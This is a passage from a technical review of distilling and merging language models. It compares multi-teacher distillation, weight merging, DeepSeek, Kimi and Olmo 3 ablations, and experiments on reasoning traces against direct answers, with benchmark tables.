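The two Korean reports don't show which choice works better or how much the merging contributed, because they don't give scores for the specialists or for the student before merging. The finished Solar Open 2 scored 92.4% on LiveCodeBench and 95.7% on the 2026 AIME, and the finished Motif 3 scored 83.2% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. Upstage reports that its previous model scored 56.5% on LiveCodeBench, but Solar Open 2 also differs from that model in size, architecture and training data.

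During the merging stage, Xiaomi's student rose from 89.3% to 94.1% on the 2025 AIME, where the best teacher had 93.9%, and from 77.5% to 83.2% on LiveCodeBench, where the best teacher had 82.6%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it closed only about a third of the gap to its teacher. Its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best available teacher there was the student's own earlier version. By default, Xiaomi adds a reward for correct results to the teachers' grades, so some of these gains may come from ordinary reinforcement learning. That reward could also explain why the student scored slightly higher than the best teachers on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

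Several research teams have run cleaner comparisons. They score the starting model, each specialist alone and the merged student on the same tests, so one can calculate the share of a specialist's gain that survives:

(merged − start) / (specialist − start).

Ma and colleagues merged three specialists into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, repeated each training run five times on a 3-billion-parameter model. Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-MOPD*, taught one small student with two sets of teachers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, used Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The shares below are calculated from their scores, averaged over the tests in each domain.

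| Experiment | Student's parameters | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 30 billion | 91% | 95% |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 billion | 101% | 84% |
| Fang and colleagues, closely related teachers | 1.5 billion | 72% | 94% |
| Fang and colleagues, larger teachers developed separately | 1.5 billion | 24% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues, standard method | 9 billion | none | 48% |
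| Li and colleagues, rescaled grades | 9 billion | 72% | 22% |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because the specialists' gains are often small. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the mathematics specialist scored 5.5 points higher than the starting model, and the merged student's score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across runs. That variation alone gives the share of the specialist's gain that the student achieved a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

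Averaging the specialists' weights needs no further training, but in the same experiment the averaged model kept 31% of the specialists' overall gain, compared with 94% for the merged student. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap, with 33% for averaging and 94% for distillation.

Their experiment also tests whether having the student write the answers helps. A student fine-tuned on the specialists' written answers kept 82% of the gain overall. It did slightly better than the specialist at following instructions and kept 81% of the gain in mathematics, but only 65% in software engineering. The software test, SWE-bench Verified, asks a model to fix real bugs by editing files and running commands over many steps. Exposure bias should be most harmful there, because each step depends on the state left by the student's earlier actions. In mathematics, training on the student's own answers scored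 58.4%, against 58.2% for joint reinforcement learning on all the domains, a difference well within the noise for two years of AIME problems.

Li and colleagues found the opposite ranking. At all three model sizes, students that copied written answers had higher average scores than students that learned from grades. At 9 billion parameters, the copying student averaged 62.6% over six tests, against 58.4% for standard multi-teacher distillation and 59.6% for their improved version. It also beat the programming specialist at programming. However, the training conditions were unequal. The written answers could run to about 16,000 tokens, close to the tests' limit of 16,384, while the other students wrote at most 8,192 tokens in training. The copying student had therefore seen complete long solutions that the others could not practise writing. Until someone repeats the comparison with equal lengths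 and compute, the claim that grading beats copying is plausible for long tasks with many steps but not established in general.

### Where the teachers interfere

Li and colleagues found that when the mathematics specialist was the only teacher, the student with 9 billion parameters kept 92% of its gain in mathematics, so the student could learn from that teacher. But the gain disappeared when the programming and instruction-following specialists were added as teachers.

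The cause was the size of the grades, log p_T − log p_S, which varied far more from token to token for the instruction-following specialist than for the mathematics specialist. For the 4-billion-parameter student at the start of training, the instruction-following loss supplied 94% of the combined gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change, even though the loss weighted the three domains equally.

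The team's remedy multiplies each domain's grades by

w = σ_all / σ_domain,

where σ is the standard deviation of the grades, over all tokens or over one domain's. It limits w to between 0.25 and 4. The multiplier for instruction following sat at the lower limit in most batches, while the one for mathematics was between about 1.5 and 2.1. Average scores rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points across the three sizes, and the improvement held over three training runs at each size. Turning down instruction following alone achieved most of this at the two smaller sizes. At 9 billion parameters, the share kept in programming fell, as the table shows, but the programming specialist's whole gain was only about three points.

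Training from different teachers can also conflict. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, compared joint training with training from one teacher at a time. A Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters scored 46.1% in mathematics and 61.2% in programming after joint training in both subjects, against 44.3% and 60.9% with the single teachers. The medical teacher alone raised the student's score on medical questions from 41.0% to 47.9%. Joint training with the medical and mathematics teachers left that score at 39.5%, below where it had started, though performance in mathematics did not decline.

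The subject may not be the only reason, because the mathematics and programming teachers were versions of the student's own model, while another developer had built the medical teacher from a larger model. Tian and colleagues recovered the medical gain by having the other teachers grade the same answers and weakening the updates on which the teachers disagreed. When the student trained on all three subjects, its medical score was 48.5%, compared with 41.0% under the standard method.

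Fang and colleagues show how much the teachers' origin can matter. Their first set of teachers was related to the student. The second was unrelated, and although it was larger and in most respects stronger, the student gained much less from it, reaching 36.5% on AIME 2024 compared with 46.0% with the related teachers. A likely explanation is that training with the reverse divergence teaches the student little about methods it rarely tries. An unrelated teacher also grades text unlike its own, so more of its low scores may reflect style. Training lasted only 62 updates, and the student might have caught up with more. When the team also trained the student to match the teachers' internal activations, the overall share of the gain it kept rose from 16% to between 25% and 27%.

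*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to train a student on unrelated teachers, called Δ-MOPD. It measures how each teacher's scores changed during its specialist training and adds that change to the student's original scores. The student then learns what the teacher gained from that training without also learning the teacher's earlier tendencies.

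Most of these experiments merge models that reason at length. Motif Technologies, for example, allowed sequences of up to 163,840 tokens during merging. Tian and colleagues' students are closer to chat models because they ran with thinking disabled. Their gains were large, and the mathematics teacher alone raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 15.4% to 44.3%. But a mathematics answer that the team reproduces contains "Alternatively", a word typical of reasoning traces. The student had probably begun to reason at length in its visible answer, in which case the gain doesn't show that it became better at answering briefly.

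### Merging without any training

Averaging weights performs badly partly because it shrinks every specialist's contribution. With three specialists, each one's change to the original weights counts for only a third. An alternative, called task arithmetic, adds the changes at full size:

θ = θ₀ + Σ (θ_specialist − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the weights of the shared starting model. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, this simple sum had a higher average score than their improved distillation at all three sizes, for instance 60.5% against 59.6% at 9 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues found it weaker than distillation but still far better than averaging, with 86% of the gain kept. Developers who want to justify the cost of distillation therefore need to compare it with the sum as well as with the average.

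Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, refine the idea by taking account of what each layer of the network actually processes. They worked with two specialists, for mathematics and for programming, that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 7B had trained from the same base model. Each specialist answered 256 problems from its own domain. The team kept 175 mathematics answers and 92 programs that were correct and complete, and ran each specialist over its own answers to record the inputs x to every layer. For each layer, they then solved for the weights W that minimise

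Σ_d E‖Wx − W_d x‖²,

where W_d is specialist d's version of the layer. The merged layer should reproduce the mathematics specialist's output on mathematical text and the programming specialist's output on code. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, so the merging took a few GPU-hours per specialist and no training steps.

The merged model averaged 61.1% over seven tests, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the programming specialist. It matched the mathematics specialist on AIME 2024, at 50.0%, but scored lower on AIME 2025, at 38.3% compared with 43.3%. That gap is six correct answers out of 120, and the team found no shortfall when it scored both models in the same number format. Selecting the answers was essential because a few of the mathematics answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and these made up a large share of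 all the tokens. With those answers included, the method did no better on AIME 2025 than simply adding the changes.

By the formula used in the table, the merged model keeps 94% of the specialists' gain in both mathematics and programming. This figure overstates the method's success because the starting point was a raw base model and much of the gain was common to both specialists. The programming specialist scored 85.6% on MATH-500, up from the base model's 63.4%, a gain more than three quarters as large as the mathematics specialist's. The team also did not compare its method with distilling the same two specialists into a student.

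## What developers' before-and-after tests show

To measure what a chat model gains from a reasoning model's outputs, a developer has to train the same model with and without those outputs and test both versions under the same conditions. Researchers call a test that adds or removes one ingredient of training an ablation. DeepSeek published a small one with V3, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published another with its Olmo 3 models. Most of the merging experiments don't measure this gain, because they start from models that already reason at length. Many of the other gains developers report come from comparing different models or successive versions of one model.

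### DeepSeek's test on an older model

DeepSeek ran its ablation on DeepSeek-V2.5, the predecessor of V3. It trained one version on short chains of thought and another on answers from the expert models that had learned from R1. The V3 report gives these results:

| | Short-chain data | Expert data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, score | 31.1% | 37.4% | +6.3 points |
| LiveCodeBench, mean length | 718 tokens | 783 tokens | +9% |
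| MATH-500, score | 74.6% | 83.2% | +8.6 points |
| MATH-500, mean length | 769 tokens | 1,510 tokens | +96% |

Scores rose by similar amounts in mathematics and programming, but the gain in mathematics came with far more extra text. The second version solved 43 more of the 500 mathematics problems and wrote answers almost twice as long, or about 8,600 extra tokens for each additional problem solved, compared with about 1,000 in programming.

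The gain in mathematics may therefore have come from the student choosing better methods and making fewer slips, or from writing out more steps, since each extra token gives the model another pass through the network before it answers. A baseline that also wrote 1,500 tokens might have closed part of the gap, but DeepSeek did not report one. Length is less likely to explain the gain in programming, because 65 extra tokens are only enough for a few lines of comments or a short plan. DeepSeek acknowledged the trade-off between accuracy and length and wrote that it chose V3's settings to balance the two, but did not give the settings.

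The test also doesn't isolate R1's contribution. The experts' answers carried habits learned from R1, but reinforcement learning had also made the experts more accurate, and rejection sampling had removed their bad answers. DeepSeek could have trained other experts by reinforcement learning without R1 data, filtered their answers the same way and fine-tuned a third version of V2.5 on them. If that version had also reached 83% on MATH-500, the habits learned from R1 would have added nothing to the score.

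DeepSeek reports one training run for each version, so the variation between runs is unknown. A result on V2.5 also does not transfer directly to V3, because the newer base model might already have had some of the skills that V2.5 learned from the data, or might have been able to learn more from that data. DeepSeek left the AIME out of the ablation, although long reasoning makes a large difference on that test and DeepSeek used AIME scores to argue that distillation had worked for V3.

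### What V3's own scores can show

DeepSeek treated V3's lead over other developers' models in mathematics as evidence that distillation from R1 was effective. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-72B, a chat model from Alibaba, scored 23.3%. But the two models differ in size, architecture, pre-training data and almost all of their post-training.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for both base models before any fine-tuning. V3's base model scored 62.6% on MATH, and Qwen2.5-72B's scored 62.1%. V3's was slightly behind on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on a group of programming tests. These scores suggest that V3 did not start with an advantage, so much of its 16-point lead on the AIME probably came from post-training. However, these tests are easier than the AIME and could miss a difference that matters only on hard problems. V3's post-training also included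 reinforcement learning with checked answers, which could have produced some of the lead without R1.

V3 and the published R1 have the same base model, so comparing them rules out the base model as a cause of differences in their scores. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, the hardest of the three tests here, which was about twice V3's score even after distillation. On LiveCodeBench, R1 scored 65.9% and V3 36.2%. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, where R1 scored 97.3% and V3 90.2%.

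DeepSeek did not publish a score for a version of V3 trained without the R1 data. Without that score, we can't calculate how much of R1's advantage V3 acquired by the method used for the merged students, with R1 in place of the specialist. Distillation would have closed 26% of the gap to R1 if that version had scored 25% on the AIME, but only 9% if it had scored 35%.

### Gains between successive versions

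DeepSeek released an updated chat model, V3-0324, in March 2025. It reports that the model's AIME score rose from 39.6% to 59.4% and its LiveCodeBench score from 39.2% to 49.2%. The release notes also describe the model's Chinese writing as aligned with R1's style, which suggests that R1 influenced the new training data. But they don't attribute any of the mathematics gain to those data, and Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *DeepSeek V3 0324*, states that DeepSeek supplied no benchmarking methodology. Better distillation could explain a 20-point gain, but so could more reinforcement learning or longer answers.

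Alibaba's small Qwen3 models improved even more. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares the original Qwen3-4B in its direct mode with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version that only answers directly. Scores rose from 19.1% to 47.4% on AIME 2025 and from 12.1% to 31.0% on the 2025 HMMT competition.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that the original model had itself learned both modes from larger Qwen3 models, so this comparison isn't between a distilled model and an undistilled one. The Qwen team had also evidently changed much more than the mathematics data, because the later version improved at tasks that have little to do with long reasoning. Its score on WritingBench, a test of writing, rose from 68.5 to 83.4.

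The Qwen3-VL report also presents the strong results of its small models as evidence for distillation from larger ones. Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct scored 46.6% on AIME 2025, far above the original Qwen3-4B. As with DeepSeek's comparison of V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, the models differ in too many ways to credit the gain to one cause. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* comes closer to an ablation. In its preliminary experiments on small models, distillation gave higher pass@1 and pass@64 scores than the full four-stage training process. But both methods produce a model with a reasoning mode and a direct mode, so the comparison does not show how much the direct mode gains from reasoning data.

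Other reports provide less direct evidence. *Kimi K2*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes several stages of post-training, including many synthetic agent tasks and a joint round of reinforcement learning, so the finished model's scores reflect their combined effect. The before-and-after result for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, described earlier, concerns how training weights long and short answers, not where the answers came from.

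### Making a reasoning model answer briefly

Moonshot AI approached the problem from the other direction with an earlier model, Kimi k1.5, in January 2025. It first trained a model to reason at length, which scored 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on MATH-500, and then tried four ways of shortening its answers:

- Averaging the weights of the long-reasoning model with those of a model that gives shorter answers.
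- Sampling eight answers to each question and fine-tuning the model on the shortest correct one.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Moonshot AI preferred the shortest correct answer and rejected longer ones, including correct answers that were much longer than necessary.
- A second round of reinforcement learning with a lower token limit and a reward for brevity.

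The reward for brevity compares answers to the same problem. For an answer of length ℓ, the length term is

λ = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min),

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would receive +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer receives λ only if λ is negative, and otherwise 0, so the model gains nothing by guessing quickly.

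The version shortened by reinforcement learning scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, averaging about 3,300 tokens per answer. That was almost 17 points below the original reasoning model. On MATH-500, an easier test, it scored 94.6%, a loss of less than two points. Moonshot AI advertised an advantage of up to 550% over chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is a relative difference between models from different developers, so it has the same weakness as DeepSeek's comparison with Qwen2.5-72B. All four shortening methods also start from the reasoning model. Comparing them shows which one preserves the most accuracy at a given length, but not how a chat model trained from the same base without long reasoning would have scored.

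*Ada-R1* (2025) includes an outside test of the DPO approach on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. For training, the researchers labelled the shortest sampled answer as preferred and the longest as rejected. Answers became about a third shorter, while the average score over five mathematics tests (calculated from the individual scores) fell only from 61.5% to 60.4%. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 38.3% to 35.8%.

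The shortened model still wrote almost 10,000 tokens per AIME problem, far more than a user would expect from a chat model, but only 360 per GSM8K problem. Another version, which wrote short chains on every problem, scored 10.0% on AIME 2025 and 89.5% on GSM8K, where the original scored 88.9%. In this experiment, removing long reasoning eliminated most of the accuracy on competition problems but did not reduce it on school-level ones.

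### Olmo 3 and the value of a reasoning stage

Ai2 turned a reasoning model into a chat model by retraining it on direct answers. It also tested leaving out the reasoning stage. Ai2 releases both its models and its training data, so outsiders can examine what each version was trained on.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes two kinds of model, Think and Instruct. Ai2 made the 7-billion-parameter Think model by fine-tuning a base model on about 2.27 million examples with full reasoning traces. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B generated many of the traces for mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek's R1 generated those for chat and safety. To make Instruct, Ai2 trained this fine-tuned Think model further on about 2.15 million direct answers, after removing the traces from any examples that had them.

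The ablation compares this route with one that skips the Think stage. Both versions in the table had the same kind of training in direct answers, and Ai2 tested them before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

| Test | Without the Think stage | With the Think stage |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 91.1% |
| OMEGA (harder mathematics) | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| HumanEvalPlus (short programs) | 63.8% | 68.7% |
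| LiveCodeBench | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.7% | 34.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.0% | 84.7% |
| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning) | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 27.0% | 27.1% |

Ai2 reports that the Think stage hardly changed average answer length and that the Instruct model wrote succinctly, with no remnants of reasoning traces, but it doesn't give token counts for the two versions. This is still better evidence than DeepSeek's that training on reasoning traces can improve direct answers in mathematics without making them much longer. The Think stage must have produced the benefit by changing the model's weights, because the later training examples contained no traces.

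The gains are also much larger than the variation between repeated tests. When Ai2 repeated its evaluations, scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on both MATH and LiveCodeBench. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, and the comparison appears to use one run of each version.

A more serious problem is that the version with the Think stage had much more training. In the published datasets, the Instruct stage has about 270,000 mathematics examples and the Think stage adds about 858,000, many of them repeated questions with different solutions. A model trained on both stages therefore gets about four times as many worked mathematics answers as one trained only on the Instruct stage, and the traces among them are much longer. The Think data also include about 359,000 examples of following precise instructions, which may explain why the IFEval score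 rose too. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training on relevant subjects, whether or not the answers contained long reasoning.

Another Ai2 experiment shows how much the choice of subjects can matter. The team trained models on 100,000 examples with reasoning traces, then added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. The MATH score stayed between 74.0% and 74.5% with added data for chat, safety or instruction following, but rose to 82.0% with SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of problems with verified solutions. All the examples contained traces, yet the choice of additional data made a larger difference than the Think stage did for the Instruct model.

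A fair control would replace the Think stage with training on direct answers to the same questions, using the same amount of compute. Ai2 doesn't report one alongside the ablation, but the data is public, so another team could run it.

### What happened after fine-tuning

The reasoning stage improved the Instruct model, but most of the Think model's ability in competition mathematics did not show up in direct answers. The scores of the 7-billion-parameter models after each stage of training make this clear:

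| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after fine-tuning | 69.6% | 94.4% | 67.8% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 65.1% | 20.0% |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 23.5% | 79.6% | 18.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 44.3% | 87.3% | 29.5% |

Once the Think model had learned to answer directly, its AIME score fell by a factor of ten. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then added 22 points on MATH, about four times the gain from the Think stage. Ai2's ablation stops before these stages, so it doesn't show whether the gain from the Think stage lasts. Reinforcement learning might erase the difference by teaching the same skills to a model that skipped the Think stage. It might also widen it, since reinforcement learning can reward only the solutions that a model already finds some of the time.

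The preference tuning was also a form of distillation. For many of the preference pairs, Ai2 took the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In a separate test on a development version of Instruct, training on these pairs alone raised the MATH score from 65.5% to 79.1% and the LiveCodeBench score from 17.9% to 22.0%, but lowered the IFEval score from 83.2% to 78.6%.

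Length may again explain part of the gain in mathematics. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so a student trained to favor those answers learns to write more. Ai2 limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat and multi-turn pair to 100 tokens, and found that controlling length lowered scores on MATH and the AIME. It still chose the more concise model because its staff preferred the answers, and that model did better after reinforcement learning. Ai2 suggests that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed during that stage.

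Ai2 also found a case in which training on a stronger teacher's outputs made the student worse. It fine-tuned a development version of the Think model further on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, which scored higher than the student on all ten tests compared. The student's score fell from 71.0% to 61.0% on AIME 2024 and from 67.0% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench. When Ai2 instead trained the student to prefer those same traces to traces from Qwen3-0.6B, the scores rose to 75.7% and 72.6%. Ai2 attributes the drop to Qwen3-32B's traces being weaker than the data the student had already learned from. A teacher's higher test scores therefore don't guarantee that training on its outputs will help a particular student.

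The larger Instruct model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 12.7% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning and 67.8% after reinforcement learning, which allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Ai2 does not give answer lengths with these scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better short answers and how much from a return to long reasoning.

*Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) raises the same concern about experiments whose students are Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. Such a student may appear to learn from its teacher when it is only bypassing the switch and using reasoning it learned earlier. The researchers therefore used Qwen3 base models, which have not been trained to switch between the two modes. Olmo 3 Instruct has no such switch, but its training also started from a model trained to think at length.

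## Experiments that keep the questions and change the teacher's answers

Ai2's ablation did not include a model trained on the same questions with direct answers. Researchers can add that control by collecting two or more sets of answers to the same questions and training a copy of the student on each set. If one copy scores higher, the difference can't be due to the base model or the questions.

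### One teacher with thinking on and off

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025; retitled *Scale or Reason?* in a revised version) used a single teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to answer every question twice, once with thinking on and once with thinking off. This produced 1.3 million pairs of answers to general questions and 300,000 pairs in mathematics. The students were five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained with fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

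Two problems from the mathematics set illustrate the difference in length. For the limit of ((n − 10)/(n + 1))³ⁿ⁺¹ as n grows, the teacher gave e⁻³³ both times, using 1,417 characters with thinking off and 11,225 with thinking on. For the number of integer solutions to xyz = 2003, it gave 12 both times, using 2,806 characters with thinking off and 26,747 with thinking on.

After training on the general questions, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 66.3% on open-ended mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME problems) when it learned from reasoning traces, and 45.0% when it learned from direct answers. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter student trained on direct answers, both on mathematics and on open-ended tasks. Traces helped less consistently on general multiple-choice questions, where direct answers remained competitive for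 the smallest students.

Training on the mathematics questions alone gave narrower benefits. On mathematics tests, students trained on reasoning traces did better than those trained on direct answers only if they had about 1.5 billion parameters or more, and the smallest students lost accuracy. On other open-ended tasks, such as reading comprehension, traces were better only at 14 billion parameters.

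However, the student that scored 66.3% had learned to write long traces before its answers, so the 21-point difference measures the value of learning to reason at length, not how much a chat model's short answers would improve. The teacher is also much less accurate with thinking off, so unless the researchers removed wrong answers, the direct-answer students learned from more mistakes.

The revised version of the study covers code only through multiple-choice questions and program summarization tasks. The study does not test competition programming.

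### Accuracy at equal cost

The reasoning students' answers were roughly 5 to 20 times as long as the direct ones. Since each token takes more computation in a larger model, a developer with a fixed amount of computation can choose between a small model that reasons at length and a larger one that answers directly. Boizard and colleagues estimated the computation each student needed and plotted its accuracy against that amount. A student is on the plot's frontier if no other student is more accurate with the same amount of computation or less.

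In most settings, direct-answer students were on or near the frontier of accuracy against inference compute, because reasoning adds so much compute. On open-ended tasks, a reasoning student used about seven times as much as a direct-answer student of the same size. By a rough calculation, a reasoning student with 3 billion parameters therefore uses about as much compute as a direct-answer student with 21 billion, but is only about as accurate as one with 14 billion.

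As model size increased, the students trained on direct answers stopped improving sooner than those trained on reasoning, which came close to the frontier above 7 billion parameters. The largest students had 14 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning becomes the more efficient option in much larger models.

The researchers also tried to reduce computation by stopping the reasoning students after a fixed number of tokens, which might have cut off mostly wrong answers because those tended to be longer. The limit substantially reduced accuracy, and the students were no more accurate for the amount of computation they used than before. On some mathematics tests, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens improved accuracy.

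The paper is inconsistent about the cost of training. In one passage, students with at least 25% reasoning data, including those trained only on traces, reach the frontier as they get larger. In another, students trained only on traces never reach it. In both passages, mixtures of direct answers and traces can reach the frontier, so a developer with a limited training budget has little reason to use traces alone.

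### Mixing direct answers with traces

The mixtures are also the part of the study closest to a general chat model. Each student trained on the teacher's answer with its trace for a chosen share of the questions, and on the direct answer for the rest. Unlike DeepSeek's experts, these students had no label indicating which style to write.

When reasoning traces made up 25% to 50% of the training examples, students scored significantly higher in mathematics than those trained on direct answers alone, and their answers stayed short. Above 50%, the students switched abruptly to long reasoning. The teacher and the questions were the same throughout, so the result suggests that students can get some of the benefit of traces while still giving short answers.

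The effect was unstable, though, with accuracy varying considerably from one mixing ratio to the next, especially on general open-ended tasks. Boizard and colleagues therefore used a different method for the rest of their study. The published curves average over all five student sizes.

A small increase in average length can also come from a few long answers. If a long answer has seven times as many tokens as a short one, a student that reasons at length on one problem in 20 would raise its average length by only 30%. If those were mainly hard problems, the extra accuracy could still come from long reasoning. Limiting every answer to the length of an ordinary direct answer would show how much of the gain remains.

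The order of training also mattered. Students trained on direct answers and then traces did no better than students trained on traces alone. The researchers also tried the reverse order, which resembles Ai2's route from Think to Instruct. They trained students on traces for the general questions, then on direct answers in mathematics, and compared them with a control trained on direct answers in both stages.

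The students that started with traces did no better than this control, and the smaller ones often did worse. They also used more computation, because the traces were much longer than the direct answers to the same questions. This casts doubt on Ai2's explanation for its gain of 5.6 points on MATH, because Ai2 compared adding the Think stage only with adding no stage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Ai2 used different teachers and its direct-answer stage covered many subjects, not just mathematics.

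### R1's answers against a chat model's

Wang and colleagues tested the formats on a student meant to answer without long reasoning. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B with the same questions and settings, but gave each copy one of four sets of answers: the originals from public datasets, R1's final answers without the traces, summaries of R1's thinking followed by its final answers, or answers from the chat model DeepSeek-V3-0324.

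| Test | Original answers | R1's final answers | Summary plus R1's answer | V3-0324's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3% | 40.3% | 47.7% | 47.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7% | 92.2% | 91.4% | 90.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 80.5% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.4% | 76.9% | 61.2% | 76.6% |
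| AlignBench (chat, out of 10) | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

Replacing the original answers with R1's final answers raised the student's score by 8.5 points on GSM8K and 10.4 on HumanEval. Answers from V3-0324 produced the same HumanEval score and a GPQA score 7.6 points higher than R1's did. Most of the improvement in programming could therefore have come from using a better model's answers, whether or not that model reasons at length. A developer who compares new reasoning data only with an old dataset can't tell whether an improvement comes from the teacher's reasoning or from its being a better model.

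The student trained on R1's answers clearly outscored the one trained on V3-0324's answers only on MMLU, where the V3-0324 student scored 12 points lower than even the student trained on the original answers. Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop, which may have more to do with how the student answers multiple-choice questions than with what it knows. On GSM8K, the R1 student led the V3-0324 student by two points, a small margin for one training run.

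The summaries seem to have supplied some of what R1's bare answers lacked. They raised the student's GPQA score from 40.3% to 47.7%, level with the score from V3-0324's answers, and improved both chat scores. But the student lost almost 16 points on IFEval and about five on HumanEval. Ordinary answers from V3-0324 would have been simpler to collect and would have avoided those losses, though the student's MMLU score would have been lower.

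The paper's text and table are inconsistent on chat quality. According to the text, training on R1's answers slightly lowered scores on both AlignBench and MT-Bench, but in the table MT-Bench falls by 0.1 and AlignBench rises from 6.2 to 6.9. The researchers think R1's final answers are too terse for conversation. That explanation fits the comparison with V3-0324 better, since the student trained on V3-0324's answers scored higher on both tests.

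The tests didn't include AIME or LiveCodeBench, and the paper doesn't report answer lengths. GSM8K and HumanEval are much easier, so the experiment can't show whether R1's final answers would be better training data than a chat model's for competition problems. R1's lead over chat models is much larger on those problems, but a final answer without the working may also teach the student less.

### A chat model that had learned from R1

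V3-0324 is an imperfect control because it had probably learned from reasoning outputs. DeepSeek had trained the original V3 on answers derived from R1, and the March 2025 update aligned the model's Chinese writing with R1's style. The update also used reinforcement learning techniques from R1, according to 新智元's Chinese technology news article *暴击GPT-4.5,DeepSeek-V3-0324官方报告出炉!系统提示、最佳温度全放出*.

Neither DeepSeek nor the article gives the share of reasoning outputs in V3-0324's training data.

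DeepSeek may have used R1 data in its chat models even before V3. According to DeepSeek's change log (*更新日志*), an update to DeepSeek-V2.5 on 10 December 2024 raised its MATH-500 score from 74.8% to 82.8%. In the ablation described earlier, R1-derived expert data raised V2.5's score from 74.6% to 83.2%. The change log does not give a cause for the improvement, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

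Wang and colleagues' result therefore has two possible explanations. R1's final answers may have no particular advantage as training data for short programs and science questions. Or they may have an advantage that V3-0324 had already learned from R1, in which case the student in the control group also benefited from a reasoning model indirectly, through V3-0324's answers.

Boizard and colleagues' teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, raises a similar problem. The Qwen team taught it to reason before adding the direct mode, so even the answers with thinking off came from a model trained to reason. The experiment isolates the effect of including the trace, but not the effect of the teacher's own training to reason. Measuring that would require a chat model of similar ability that had never trained on reasoning outputs, and such models are probably hard to find among recent releases.

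### Stronger teachers and better students

Experiments with long reasoning traces have found a much weaker connection between a teacher's skill and its students' performance than earlier work did, so the model with the highest test scores may not be the best teacher. In 2022, Ho and colleagues had found that students improved as their teachers did, particularly on simple tasks such as working out dates. The students in the long-trace experiments are reasoning models, so those results apply most directly to developers who train on full traces.

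In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models (the teachers) answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models (the students) on each teacher's traces. They generated every dataset three times and averaged the results. The table shows average scores over four tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500) for six of the teachers and three of the students.

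| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 77.1% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 51.8% | 28.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 52.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 52.0% | 26.5% |

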